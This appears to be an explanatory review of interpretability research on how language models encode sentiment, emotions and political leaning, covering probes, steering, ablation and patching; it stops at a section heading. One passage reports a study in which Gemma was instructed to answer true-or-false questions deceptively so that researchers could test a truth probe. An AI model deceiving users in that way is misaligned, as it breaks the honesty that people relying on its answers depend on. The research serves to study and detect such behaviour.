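# How language models represent stance and sentiment on contested topics

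## What are stance and sentiment, and what would it mean for a model to have them?

Stance is a position for, against or neutral towards a named target, such as a policy, a person or a claim. Sentiment is the positive or negative tone of a text, whatever its stance. Researchers first used both terms to study human writing, and they now apply them to large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models learn to write by predicting the next word in an enormous body of text, which includes arguments for and against positions on many contested topics, meaning questions on which informed people disagree. People also ask the assistants about these topics. Whether a model "has" a stance on one depends on which of at least four meanings of the phrase is intended.

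### Tone and position

Take a proposal to charge drivers for entering a city centre. Four invented sentences show how tone and position come apart.

| | Supports the charge | Opposes the charge |
|---|---|---|
| **Positive tone** | "The charge is a gift to this city: quiet streets, and buses that finally run on time." | "I love seeing the market fill up with families who drive in from the villages, and I hope they always can." |
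| **Negative tone** | "I'm sick of breathing exhaust because drivers won't pay for the damage they do. Charge them." | "This charge is a rotten deal that punishes nurses on the night shift." |

A program that sorts these sentences by tone gets the rows right and learns nothing about the columns.

The stance label also depends on how the target is named. If the target is called "free access to the centre by car", the two columns swap labels, but the tone of every sentence stays the same. *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets* (Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko, 2016) makes the same point with a tweet in favour of legalising abortion, which counts as "against" when the target is the pro-life movement. The survey *Stance Detection on Social Media* (2020) defines stance as a function of a text or its author given a target, with three possible values (favour, against or none). Sentiment has no such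 clear definition. *What is Sentiment Meant to Mean to Language Models?* (2024) points out that researchers use the word for both emotion and opinion, which need not align. VADER's creators present it, a popular word list for scoring tone, as a measure of both.

Mohammad and colleagues built a dataset to measure how much this matters in real writing. They collected 4,163 tweets on five targets familiar to Americans: atheism, climate change as a real concern, the feminist movement, Hillary Clinton and the legalisation of abortion. At least eight people judged each tweet's stance towards its target. A few months later, at least five people judged each tweet's tone without seeing the target. The researchers then tested how well a perfect tone detector would identify stance. They used the human tone labels as the detector's output and chose for each target whichever rule worked better (positive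 means in favour, or positive means against). They scored the result with an F-score, which runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

Predicting stance from perfect knowledge of a tweet's tone scored 53.1 on average across the five targets. Always guessing each target's most common stance scored 40.1, and a simple classifier that used only the short runs of words and letters in a tweet scored 58.0. When all the tweets were pooled, the tone rule scored 57.2, below the constant guess at 65.2. Tone helped a good deal with atheism (65.8) and hardly at all with abortion (41.3, against 40.3 for the constant guess).

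This is partly because people often argue about one thing by talking about another. Someone who calls Jeb Bush the only sane Republican in the race, for example, has taken a position on Donald Trump without mentioning him. In about a third of the tweets, the writer's opinion concerned something other than the target. This was true of 27% of the tweets against a target, compared with 5% of those in favour. The researchers gathered the tweets through hashtags, many of them partisan, so the exact percentages apply only to this sample.

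The annotators found evidence that the writer was neutral in fewer than 1% of the tweets. Nearly all the tweets labeled "neither" contained no clue to the writer's stance. Similarly, a model's declining to pick a side is weak evidence that it is neutral.

### Four things people call "the model's stance"

The simplest of these is recognition. A model can label an opinion piece as for or against the city-centre charge. To show this, a researcher needs human labels on texts the model has not seen, a baseline such as always guessing the most common label, and test items in which tone and position don't match, as in the table. Success is unsurprising, because tracking which side the writer is on helps a model predict how an opinion piece continues. A model can also classify both sides' arguments perfectly without favouring either side.

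A model can voice a stance on request, as when a user asks for the best case against the charge. Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, asked six models to argue each side of 220 contested questions. On a scale where 4 means the answer follows the request completely, the models averaged 3.87, and the side they took when forced to choose barely showed in their answers. A one-sided essay written on request is therefore evidence of what the user asked for, not of the side the model would choose. Such essays can show whether the model serves both sides equally well, but only if researchers use paired prompts, which are alike except for the side they name.

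Role-play can also change a model's words while leaving much of its internal state unchanged. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) instructed Llama 3.3 70B to speak as historical figures with outdated beliefs. The model took on the identity in every test answer, but its internal signals of true and false changed little. The study tested statements with known answers, so its result applies to contested topics only by analogy.

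A model's default stance is the one it expresses when nobody has asked for a side, so the researcher first has to check that the question is open. The labelling guide in *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) gives a workable test, which is whether a cooperative chatbot would write something one-sided simply by doing what the prompt asks. A request for an essay on how immigration harms the economy is not open, even though the user has asserted nothing. A request to explain the immigration debate is open even if the user calls the whole debate exhausting, because annoyance is a tone and doesn't favour a side.

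One neutral question is not enough to establish a model's default stance. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) put each question to each model in three paraphrases and took the majority answer. Every model reversed its position at least once when a question was reworded, and Mistral did so in 11 cases. A claim about a default stance therefore needs many wordings, repeated samples and a stated baseline. An answer is left-leaning only relative to a baseline, and the verdict can change depending on whether that baseline is the midpoint of a questionnaire, the average voter in one country or equal treatment of two opposing requests.

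Last, a model might compute a stance internally but give an answer that takes no side. People, too, can hold views they don't express. In *Enhancing user stance detection on social media using language models*, Bhattacharya, Zhang and colleagues (2025) treat stance as a mostly public statement and attitude as the private evaluation behind it, and note that the two match imperfectly. For a model, researchers need evidence that a private evaluation exists and can't assume one from the public answer.

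What would count as finding it? The philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four requirements for an internal state that deserves comparison with a belief:

- accuracy: it is mostly right where the truth is known
- coherence: it survives rewording and fits together logically
- uniformity: one method of reading it works across subjects
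- use: the model draws on it in producing its output

The accuracy requirement can't be applied to contested topics, because there is no established truth to check against. Herrmann and Levinstein list "Keynesian economics is broadly correct" among the statements that cannot serve as test items. Pradhan and colleagues instead use the model's answer to a forced choice, made in a separate conversation, and they state explicitly that the resulting "position" describes behaviour rather than a belief. The other three requirements still apply, and checking them means looking inside the model.

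### From text to activations

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of computations called layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small neural network then transforms each token's list separately. The model uses the last token's final list to compute a probability for every possible next token. The lists at each layer are called the model's activations, and in real models each list has thousands of numbers.

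*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), explains that each layer adds its output to what it received. Information written early can therefore persist to the end without any later step using it.

The model is trained in two stages. In pretraining, it repeatedly predicts the next token in passages from a vast corpus, and training adjusts its internal settings slightly each time to make the actual next token more probable. The result is a base model, which continues text and has no particular manner of its own. Post-training turns it into an assistant. In one common form, people rate several answers to the same prompt, and further training makes answers like the higher-rated ones more likely. A stance could enter at either stage, through the balance of views in the corpus or through the example answers and ratings.

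### Reading a property with a linear probe

Much of the research rests on a working assumption that a property such as sentiment corresponds to a direction, a line through the space of activations along which the property varies. Barez and colleagues consider this a useful approximation that holds in some settings, but they cite counterexamples. To look for a direction, researchers train a linear probe, a simple classifier or regression whose only input is the activations. The probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds the results (usually with a constant) and turns the sum into a prediction.

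Suppose activations held two numbers instead of thousands, and a probe had learned to tell supporters of the city-centre charge from opponents with weights (2, −1) and a constant of zero. For a text with activation (0.6, 0.2):

score = 2 × 0.6 + (−1) × 0.2 = 1.0

The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), converts any score into a probability between 0 and 1. A score of 0 gives 0.5, and this text's score of 1.0 gives about 0.73, so the probe rates it as probably supportive. The weights come from training on labelled examples, and a fair test uses texts that were not in the training data.

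Researchers often use two measures of a probe's success. AUC is the chance that the probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. If two supportive texts score 1.0 and −0.2, and two opposing texts score 0.1 and −0.5, then three of the four possible pairs are in the right order and the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. When the property is a scale, such as a politician's place from left to right, researchers report the correlation between predicted and known positions, which runs from −1 (exactly reversed) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (a perfect straight line). Correlation ignores the zero point, so a probe that placed every politician exactly ten points too far left would still have a correlation of 1. A high correlation therefore shows that the activations order people correctly, but not where the model itself sits on the scale.

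A probe's accuracy can also depend on incidental features of its training data. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes that other researchers had trained to detect true statements, using data without negations. When they added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on one set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. Similarly, if every opponent in a stance probe's training texts is angry, the probe can score well by detecting anger rather than stance.

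### Present in the activations, or used by the model?

Even a probe that reads exactly the right property shows only that the model contains the information. Experiments have cast doubt on the common belief, noted in the review *Probing Classifiers* (2021), that a linear probe, because it is simple, reveals features the model uses.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some networks only on past-tense sentences, so that tense could not help with the task. Probes still recovered tense from these networks with 78% to 83% accuracy, where chance was 50%, and did about as well on networks trained on mixed tenses. Most of the information came from the word representations the networks started with. When these were random instead, accuracy dropped to between 60% and 63%.

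Those networks predate transformers, the design behind today's models, but transformers behave similarly. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) examined small models that process nested brackets. Probes could read the sequence's depth, distance and the bracket at the top of the stack. Erasing depth and distance barely affected performance, but performance collapsed when the attention link carrying the top bracket was cut.

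To test whether a model uses a direction, researchers change the activations and observe the output. Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activation while the model runs. In the toy example, subtracting half of (2, −1) from (0.6, 0.2) gives (−0.4, 0.7), and the probe's score drops from 1.0 to −1.5, a probability of about 0.18. Ablation removes the part of the activation that lies along the direction. In the example, this leaves (0.2, 0.4), with a score of 0 and a probability of 0.5. Both changes alter the probe's score by arithmetic alone, so the experiment tests whether the model's text also changes when it continues from the altered activation.

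Often only part of what a probe detects affects the model's output. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They studied a truth probe on the model's activations, which they split into thousands of learned components. Removing components that both the probe and the model's answer depended on flipped 13% to 27% of the answers. Removing the same number of components that only the probe weighted heavily flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. On data not used to select the components, the gap narrowed to 12% for the shared components and 8.5% for the probe-only ones.

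Interventions can also mislead. An ablation that changes nothing does not prove that the model does not use the information, because the model may hold a second copy elsewhere. This seems to have happened in Pradhan and colleagues' experiments, where steering against the model's side reversed the replies of two out of three models, but ablating the same direction left replies unchanged. Steering can make a direction seem more relevant to stance than it is, because a hard enough push can disturb several properties at once and change the output for unrelated reasons. Pradhan and colleagues therefore also pushed equally hard in a random direction, which did not reverse the replies.

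## How is sentiment encoded inside a language model?

The idea that a language model might keep sentiment in one identifiable place goes back to *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017), which describes a network trained to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews. The network was recurrent, an older design that carries a running summary of the text from one character to the next. One of the 4,096 numbers in this summary tracked the sentiment of the passage. A classifier using only this "sentiment neuron" sorted IMDB film reviews into positive and negative with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for one using all 4,096 numbers. When the researchers fixed the neuron at its positive or negative extreme, the network generated reviews with that sentiment, although the negative ones sometimes contained praise.

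Nobody had given the network labels for tone. But tone is unusually useful for predicting the text of a product review, so the result didn't show whether a model trained on general text would encode sentiment as compactly.

### The sentiment direction

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, looked for sentiment in GPT-2 small and two Pythia models, all transformers trained on general text. They generated film reviews from a template, such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it. Conclusion: This movie is". The adjective and verb were either both positive or both negative, and the model was supposed to continue with a word like "great" or "terrible". Since the reviews differed only in those two words, the researchers could compare activations without differences in topic or length affecting the comparison.

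They recorded the activation *a* at each adjective and looked for a sentiment direction in five ways:

- **Mean difference** subtracts the average activation for the negative reviews, N, from the average for the positive ones, P: d = (1/|P|) Σ a_p − (1/|N|) Σ a_n.
- **Logistic regression** trains a linear probe, P(positive) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·a)), and uses its weights scaled to length one, w/‖w‖.
- **K-means** sorts the activations into two clusters without seeing the labels and takes the line between their centres.
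- **Principal component analysis (PCA)** finds the line along which the activations vary most, also without labels.
- **Distributed alignment search (DAS)** trains a direction so that changing the model's value along it changes the model's output as much as possible.

The researchers compared the directions using cosine similarity, which is 100% for two directions that point the same way and 0% for two at right angles. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the five directions had similarities of 72.6% to 99.1% with one another, and none had more than 2.4% similarity to a random direction. The methods therefore found much the same difference in the template data. Because all five directions came from the same adjectives, their similarity doesn't show that the difference is the same in other kinds of text.

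The researchers therefore tested the directions on ordinary web text. They took the words with the most extreme values and asked GPT-4 to label each word's tone in context. The labels matched the directions' predictions 78% to 89% of the time, depending on the method. Most words with middling values were neutral.

A word's value along the sentiment direction also changes as the model processes the context. In "You never fail", the word "fail" is negative in GPT-2 small's first layers and becomes positive a few layers later. Tigges and colleagues built 27 examples of negation and found that the value at the negated word flipped between the first and tenth layers in 78% to 100% of cases. A list of positive and negative words could not do this, because it would give "fail" the same score in every sentence.

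### Swapping one value between two reviews

To find out whether the model uses the direction, Tigges and colleagues turned to activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. In the directional version, they copied only the value along the sentiment direction:

1. Run the model on a positive review and record its activations.
2. Run the model on a negative review with the same number of tokens. At one layer, replace each token's value along the sentiment direction with the recorded value, leaving the rest of the activation alone.
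3. Let the model finish, and check whether its answer has switched from negative to positive.

The researchers also did the reverse. If u is the direction scaled to length one, *a* is an activation from the first run and *b* is the matching one from the second, the patched activation is:

b′ = b + ((a − b)·u) u

Suppose the sentiment direction is u = (0.6, 0.8), and the activations are a = (1, 0.5) for the positive review and b = (−1, −0.5) for the negative one. Their values along u are 1 and −1, so patching changes b to b + 2u = (0.2, 1.1). The patched activation has the positive review's value along u, but everything else still comes from the negative review. Unlike steering, patching doesn't require choosing an arbitrary strength, because the model produced the inserted value on a real input.

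The table shows the share of Pythia-1.4b's answers that flipped, at the best layer for each method. The template reviews used adjectives that were not used to find the directions. The real reviews were phrases from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of film-review sentences with human labels. The researchers kept only phrases that the model already classified correctly.

| Method | Template reviews | Real reviews |
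|---|---|---|
| DAS | 100.0% | 53.5% |
| Logistic regression | 86.4% | 16.8% |
| Mean difference | 81.8% | 17.4% |
| K-means | 72.7% | 14.8% |
| PCA | 72.7% | 12.3% |
| Random direction | 0.0% | 0.6% |

Changing a single number per token is therefore enough to reverse the model's answer on about half of real film reviews. Only DAS, the one method trained to change the output, achieved this. Tigges and colleagues warn that DAS can overfit and push activations into states the model would not normally reach. The four simpler methods did far better than a random direction but left more than 80% of the answers on real reviews unchanged. Part of the drop from template to real reviews may come from how the phrases were paired, since two real phrases of equal length often have their positive and negative words in different places.

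On real reviews, patching worked best in layers near the middle of the model. If the direction reflected only the tone of individual words, patching should have worked best in the first or last layer.

### Sentiment gathers at commas and nouns

Tigges and colleagues found that GPT-2 small classifies the template reviews by two routes, both of which use attention heads, the units that move information between tokens. In the simpler route, heads at the end of the prompt take the tone directly from the words that carry it. In the other, some heads first copy the tone of the adjective and verb to the word "movie" near the end, and later heads read it from there.

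A harder template describes two people, one who loves parties and one who hates them. Both receive an invitation to a gala, and the model must say whether one of them feels "excited" or "nervous". In Pythia-2.8b, the relevant attention heads drew mainly on the comma after that person's preference. The researchers swapped in values from a story with the opposite preferences and measured how much this reduced the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong answers. Swapping the values only at the words before the commas reduced the gap by 38%, swapping them only at the commas reduced it by 37%, and swapping them at both reduced it by 75%.

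The punctuation mattered more when more text followed the preferences. With nothing inserted after the preferences, swapping the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of swapping the phrases before them. With 22 tokens of irrelevant text inserted, it had 1.15 times the effect.

Tigges and colleagues then tested Pythia-2.8b on real reviews, using only those that contained a comma and that the model classified correctly. Accuracy therefore started at 100%, compared with 50% for guessing. Ablating the DAS direction at every token and every layer cut accuracy to 62%, a loss of 76% of the margin above chance. Ablating it only at commas cut accuracy to 82%, a loss of 36% of that margin and nearly half of the total effect. Ablating random directions changed accuracy by less than 1%.

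Models store other information at punctuation too. *LLM-Microscope* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2025) found that commas, articles and similar words carry a surprising amount of context, and that removing them lowers models' scores on exam questions and long-text tasks. A probe that reads only the emotional words in a passage can therefore miss much of what the model has stored about the passage's tone.

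### One shared direction, with much left over

Tigges and colleagues suspected that their direction might split into more specific ones, and later work on newer models supports this. In *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write about 221 everyday events, such as a restaurant changing the time of a reservation. Each event had a good and a bad outcome, and each outcome appeared in four styles (such as formal or casual) and for four audiences (such as specialists or children). The researchers subtracted each bad version's activation from the matching good version's, then averaged the differences to get a shared sentiment direction.

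The direction generalized well to new events. In Llama, Mistral and Gemma models, the average good–bad difference for the styles and for the audiences had a median cosine similarity of at least 0.95 to the shared direction. But for individual pairs of texts, the direction accounted for only 17% to 30% of the squared length of the difference. The averages align more closely with the direction because averaging cancels whatever varies from pair to pair.

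Some of the remainder was organised by style and audience. When Du and colleagues added its style components to Llama's activations, judges chose the steered text as the better match for the target style in 92.8% of blind comparisons, and 98.7% of the texts kept the requested positive or negative sentiment. But the 70% to 83% outside the shared direction is not all sentiment. It also includes differences in wording and in the events described, such as those between a text about a clear message and a text about a confusing one.

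It is also unclear whether positive and negative are opposite ends of one line. Tigges and colleagues found another direction, *x*, that marks strongly toned words, whether positive or negative. If *y* is the good–bad direction, then x + y points towards positive words and x − y towards negative ones, so the same activations can be described as one line with two ends or as two separate directions. The effects of steering towards the two ends aren't symmetrical. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), steering towards joy left text fairly coherent (8.45 out of 10), while steering towards anger produced profanity and near-nonsense (2.43).

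In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the sentiment direction consists of specific emotions. They extracted directions for eight emotions, including joy, gratitude, anger and fear, from two small Qwen2.5 models. Together these directions accounted for 41% to 67% of the sentiment direction's squared length, compared with about 1% or less for random directions. A probe that used only the eight emotion scores classified tweets as positive or negative with 89% to 91% accuracy, close to the 92% to 93% for a probe that used the whole activation.

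Removing the emotion directions from the activations lowered the models' own accuracy on tweets by 9 to 10 percentage points. But this disturbed the activations several times more than removing random directions did. Khan and colleagues therefore scaled the removal down until the two disturbances were the same size. Removing the emotion directions then lowered accuracy by 2.4 points more than removing random ones in the smaller model, and by 1.1 points more in the larger. On film reviews the difference was under 0.7 points, too small to distinguish from chance after correction for the number of tests.

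These losses are much smaller than the 38 points in Tigges and colleagues' ablation, but the two experiments removed different things. Tigges and colleagues removed the sentiment direction itself at every layer, whereas Khan and colleagues removed emotion directions at a single layer, and only partially in the matched test. The Qwen results still confirm that a probe can classify most texts correctly from components that only modestly affect the model's own answer.

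### Emotion concepts in Claude

The most extensive study of this kind is *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), from the AI company Anthropic. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading commercial model when the study began, write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. They averaged the model's activations across the stories for each emotion and subtracted the average for all emotions. They also removed the main patterns of variation found in emotionally neutral text, leaving one direction per emotion.

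These 171 directions differed mainly along an axis from fear and panic to joy and optimism. An emotion's position on this axis correlated at 0.81 with how pleasant people had rated that emotion in an earlier study. Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, repeated the analysis on two open models and found peak correlations of 0.76 in Apertus-8B and 0.83 in Gemma-4-E4B. The axis emerged in the second half of Apertus's layers, but in Gemma it peaked within the first 40% of layers and then faded. Its direction also changed from layer to layer, so a sentiment direction found at one layer may not work at another.

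A good–bad axis is not in itself evidence of anything sophisticated. Sofroniew and colleagues expected that a much simpler model of word meanings would show a similar structure. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) supports this. Averaging fixed word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent each word regardless of context, could identify emotions in new texts, even after the removal of every text that named the emotion or used a synonym. A story about a man who is out of work, facing arrest and left by his wife doesn't need the word "desperate", because its other words indicate the emotion.

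Vocabulary alone can't easily explain some of the Claude results. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote a message from a cheerful user who had taken Tylenol and wanted more. When they raised the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, changing only one digit, the "terrified" direction became more active in the later layers. As in GPT-2, the representations of "feeling" and "not feeling" an emotion were similar at the emotion word in early layers and diverged in later ones.

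The directions also affected what Claude chose. The researchers had the model choose between pairs of 64 activities and converted the choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. Formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. The researchers then steered the model with an emotion direction on the words naming half of the activities. Steering with "blissful" raised those activities' scores by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. Across 35 emotions, the size of the shift closely tracked how well each emotion's activation had predicted the original choices (a correlation of 0.85), which suggests that steering did more than disrupt the model.

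Sofroniew and colleagues call these directions "functional emotions" and say they don't imply that the model feels anything. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) disputes even the functional comparison, arguing that the directions alter Claude's output without the wider changes in attention, decision speed and motivation that emotions cause in animals. This dispute is about what to call the directions and doesn't affect the evidence that they influence Claude's choices.

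### Good or bad about what?

In a film review, tone and stance are nearly the same because the film is almost always the target, so the film-review experiments can't show whether a model has encoded the mood of the text or an attitude to the film. On a contested topic, tone and stance can differ, as in the four sentences about the city-centre charge, so a good–bad value for the whole text cannot represent which side the writer is on.

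A good–bad direction could still contribute to a stance if the model keeps track of what each value is about. There is good evidence that models do this for people. In the party stories, Pythia had to retrieve the right person's preference. When Claude read a sentence about two people with different emotions, a later mention of either person reactivated the representation of that person's emotion, while the other's stayed low. *Slot Machines* (2026) describes one mechanism that could help keep such attributes separate. The model it studied stored the current entity and the previous entity along separate directions, so a single token could carry information about both.

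Claude also represents each speaker's emotions separately. In dialogues, the directions for the current speaker's emotions were nearly at right angles to those for the other speaker's, including when the speakers were labeled "Person 1" and "Person 2". Sofroniew and colleagues found no convincing evidence of an emotion signal that stays active throughout a character's speech. A probe they trained to find one did well on its test data, but the natural texts that activated it most had little emotional content. They suggest that the model may instead retrieve a character's emotion when it becomes relevant. If stance works the same way, a probe applied to an arbitrary word could miss it.

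These findings concern who has a feeling, but a stance also requires an object. The experiment on Claude's preferences comes closest to including one. When researchers applied a general emotion direction to the words for one option, the model ranked that option differently. This shows that a good–bad signal can act as an attitude towards a particular thing when it is attached to the words for that thing. However, the options were tasks for an assistant, not positions in a public dispute, and the researchers added the signal themselves.

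In *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance with Causal Tracing*, Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026) studied stance on policies directly by asking two Gemma 3 and two Qwen3 models how strongly they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 7, with 239 statements from voting-advice websites. They then reworded the statements, sometimes keeping the meaning and sometimes reversing it. A model with a consistent stance should agree with either a proposal or its negation, not both, but the models often failed to switch sides when the meaning was reversed. On the type of rewording each model handled worst, the failure rate ranged from 14.3% for the larger Qwen model to 27% for the smaller Gemma, counting only pairs where the model gave a clear answer to both versions.

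Huang and colleagues also copied activations at the last token before the answer from the run on the original statement into the run on the reworded one. Copying the whole output of a middle-to-late layer did the most to restore the original answer. The difference in stance reaches the output there, but any information that affects the answer has to pass through the last token. The experiment therefore doesn't show where the model computed its stance or whether a good–bad direction was involved.

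The link between a model's representation of good and bad and its representation of a political position is still a plausible guess, because neither Huang and colleagues nor the sentiment and emotion studies tested it directly. A direct test would use texts in which tone and side vary independently, like the four sentences about the charge. Researchers could patch only the good–bad value at the words that name the charge and see whether this changes which side the model assigns to the writer.

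## How is political leaning encoded?

Studies of political leaning mostly ignore tone and look for a left-right scale in the activations. Many build on *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, in which Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) had three chat models speak as named US politicians and then tried to predict from the activations how liberal or conservative each politician was.

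### A score from voting records

To train a probe, the researchers needed a number for each politician's leaning. They used DW-NOMINATE, a standard measure in US political science based only on how members of Congress voted. It places each lawmaker in a two-dimensional space and adjusts the positions until they reproduce the recorded votes as closely as possible. In general, the more often two lawmakers vote together, the closer they end up.

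Political scientists read the first dimension as a scale from −1 (most liberal) to +1 (most conservative). A score shows where a lawmaker stands relative to other members of Congress, not to the average voter or an outside standard of what is moderate. Scores are based on votes, which party discipline can influence, so they are only an indirect guide to what a lawmaker thinks.

### Reading the score from attention heads

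Kim and colleagues wrote one prompt each for the president and everyone who served in the 116th Congress (2019–2021), 552 politicians in total. The prompts differed only in the politician's name. Each asked for a statement by that politician and began the answer with "In 2019, [name] said that". The researchers recorded the activations at the end of this opening, before the model had written any of the statement.

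The researchers trained their probes on individual attention heads. For each token, a head outputs a short list of numbers, a weighted average of information from the tokens so far. Llama-2-7b-chat has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, so they trained 1,024 probes for it, each on the 128 numbers from one head. *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025) instead traces stance to individual neurons.

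Each probe was a ridge regression, which is ordinary linear regression with a penalty on large weights. If x is a head's output for one lawmaker and y is that lawmaker's score, the regression finds the weights θ that minimise this sum over all lawmakers in the training data:

Σ (y − θ·x)² + λ‖θ‖²

The first term measures the prediction errors, and the second grows with the weights. Suppose a head output a single number, 1 for a lawmaker who scores 0.6 and −1 for one who scores −0.6. Ordinary regression would give θ = 0.6 and fit both exactly. With λ = 1, the value used in the study, ridge regression gives θ = 0.4. The smaller weight adds some error but makes the regression less likely to fit chance patterns in the sample. That was a real risk here because the study had only 276 lawmakers to set 128 weights.

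The researchers trained each probe on half of the lawmakers, tested it on the other half, then swapped the halves. They measured success with Spearman correlation, which compares the predicted and actual rankings.

| Spearman correlation | Llama-2-7b-chat | Mistral-7b-instruct | Vicuna-7b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single head (layer) | 0.854 (15) | 0.846 (16) | 0.861 (24) |
| Average of the 32 best heads | 0.870 | 0.864 | 0.885 |
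| Scores shuffled among lawmakers | 0.152 | 0.140 | 0.156 |
| News outlets, same probes | 0.798 | 0.764 | 0.720 |

Many heads in the middle layers, roughly 10 to 20, reached about 0.8. Small neural networks, which can also learn curved relationships, did no better overall. Their results were 0.001 higher in Llama-2 and 0.011 higher in Vicuna, but 0.008 lower in Mistral. A linear probe therefore predicts the score about as well as these more flexible probes.

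### From lawmakers to newspapers and essays

To test whether the lawmaker probes had captured more than facts about lawmakers, Kim and colleagues applied them, without retraining, to prompts that each named one of 400 US news outlets. They compared the results with ratings from Ad Fontes Media, whose panels each include a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning analyst. The correlations, in the last row of the table, were only moderately lower than for lawmakers.

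The probes predicted political leaning less well outside the US. Across 411 non-US political parties, the correlation between Llama-2's probe values and the Manifesto Project's left-right scores was 0.531. The correlation was above 0.84 in New Zealand, Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom, but weak or negative in some other countries.

The researchers also tested steering by adding a multiple of the probe weights to the most predictive heads while the models wrote statements on nine issues, including immigration, abortion and gun control. GPT-4o rated the political slant of the 1,134 resulting texts. On a sample of 21, its ratings agreed closely with the average of ten human raters from across the political spectrum (0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement). When the researchers steered at least 64 heads, steering in the conservative direction made the text more conservative, with correlations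 between steering strength and slant of 0.607 for Llama-2, 0.396 for Mistral and 0.381 for Vicuna. Strengths above 30 in either direction mostly produced incoherent text.

In Llama-2, steering heads in the first 21 layers shifted the slant (0.540), while steering heads in the later layers did not (−0.022). Yet one of those later heads, in layer 26, predicted lawmakers' scores with a correlation of 0.84, so political leaning can evidently be read from heads that are not useful for changing it.

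Steering could also change a text's leaning without changing its stance. Kim and colleagues gave Llama-2 a factual summary of the ADVANCE Act, a US nuclear energy law that is newer than the model's training data. The model supported the law for its environmental benefits when steered left, and for restricting fuel imports from Russia and China when steered right.

### Is one left–right axis enough?

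A single score for political leaning may be enough for the US Congress, but political scientists often need at least two for Europe. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) compares models with Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parties on two axes, one for the economic left and right and one for social and cultural questions. A party can be on the left of one axis and the right of the other. For example, France's National Front is usually described as far right but has supported left-leaning economic policies.

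This example comes from Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, who replaced the single axis with four:

| Dimension | Labelled left | Labelled right |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | Equality | Market |
| Diplomatic | Globe | Nation |
| Civil | Liberty | Authority |
| Society | Progress | Tradition |

The researchers took these categories from an online political quiz. They collected 970 news headlines and had GPT-4o write a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement about each, using keywords such as "progressive tax" or "deregulation". They then extracted directions for each dimension from eight open models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns during training).

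In layer 8 of Llama3-8B, the direction for economic equality, labelled left, had a similarity of 0.85 to the direction for civil authority, labelled right, so steering towards equality at that layer would also have pushed the model towards authority. By layer 28 the similarity had dropped to −0.17. Hu and colleagues conclude that the model's early layers mix up left and right concepts and its later layers separate them.

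However, the early figure may partly reflect the method behind it, which finds the main line of variation in the differences between paired statements. This was the weakest of the three methods at telling left from right. In Llama3-8B, it classified 84% of new statements correctly at its best layers, compared with 96% for a linear probe. Two poorly estimated directions can resemble each other because both reflect something other than politics, such as a difference in style between GPT-4o's left-leaning and right-leaning statements.

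The stronger argument for several axes is that the four specialised probes generalised better than a single left–right probe. The single probe did nearly as well as the four on statements like those in its training data, but on statements based on two public questionnaires, its accuracy fell while theirs stayed high. However, the four dimensions also cover different subjects. The economic one is about jobs, taxes and banking, and the civil one is about guns, abortion, voting and free speech, so separate directions might reflect separate topics as much as separate political values. The labels are also debatable, because the civil dimension counts liberty as left, while in the US, support for fewer restrictions on guns is usually a conservative position.

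*Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models* (Zhang, 2025) provides a different kind of evidence that a single direction does not fully capture political leaning. Zhang steered models along directions trained on DW-NOMINATE scores and asked them to judge whether 240 political statements were liberal or conservative. Llama-2 labelled most of the statements conservative when steered left and liberal when steered right, as if its own reference point had moved. Llama-3.1 often did the opposite. The same steering had little effect when models had to say whether a liberal or a conservative would vote for Joe Biden or Donald Trump, which Zhang takes as evidence of several partly separate political representations. But that prompt already states the voter's ideology, which left little for steering to change.

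### The European Parliament

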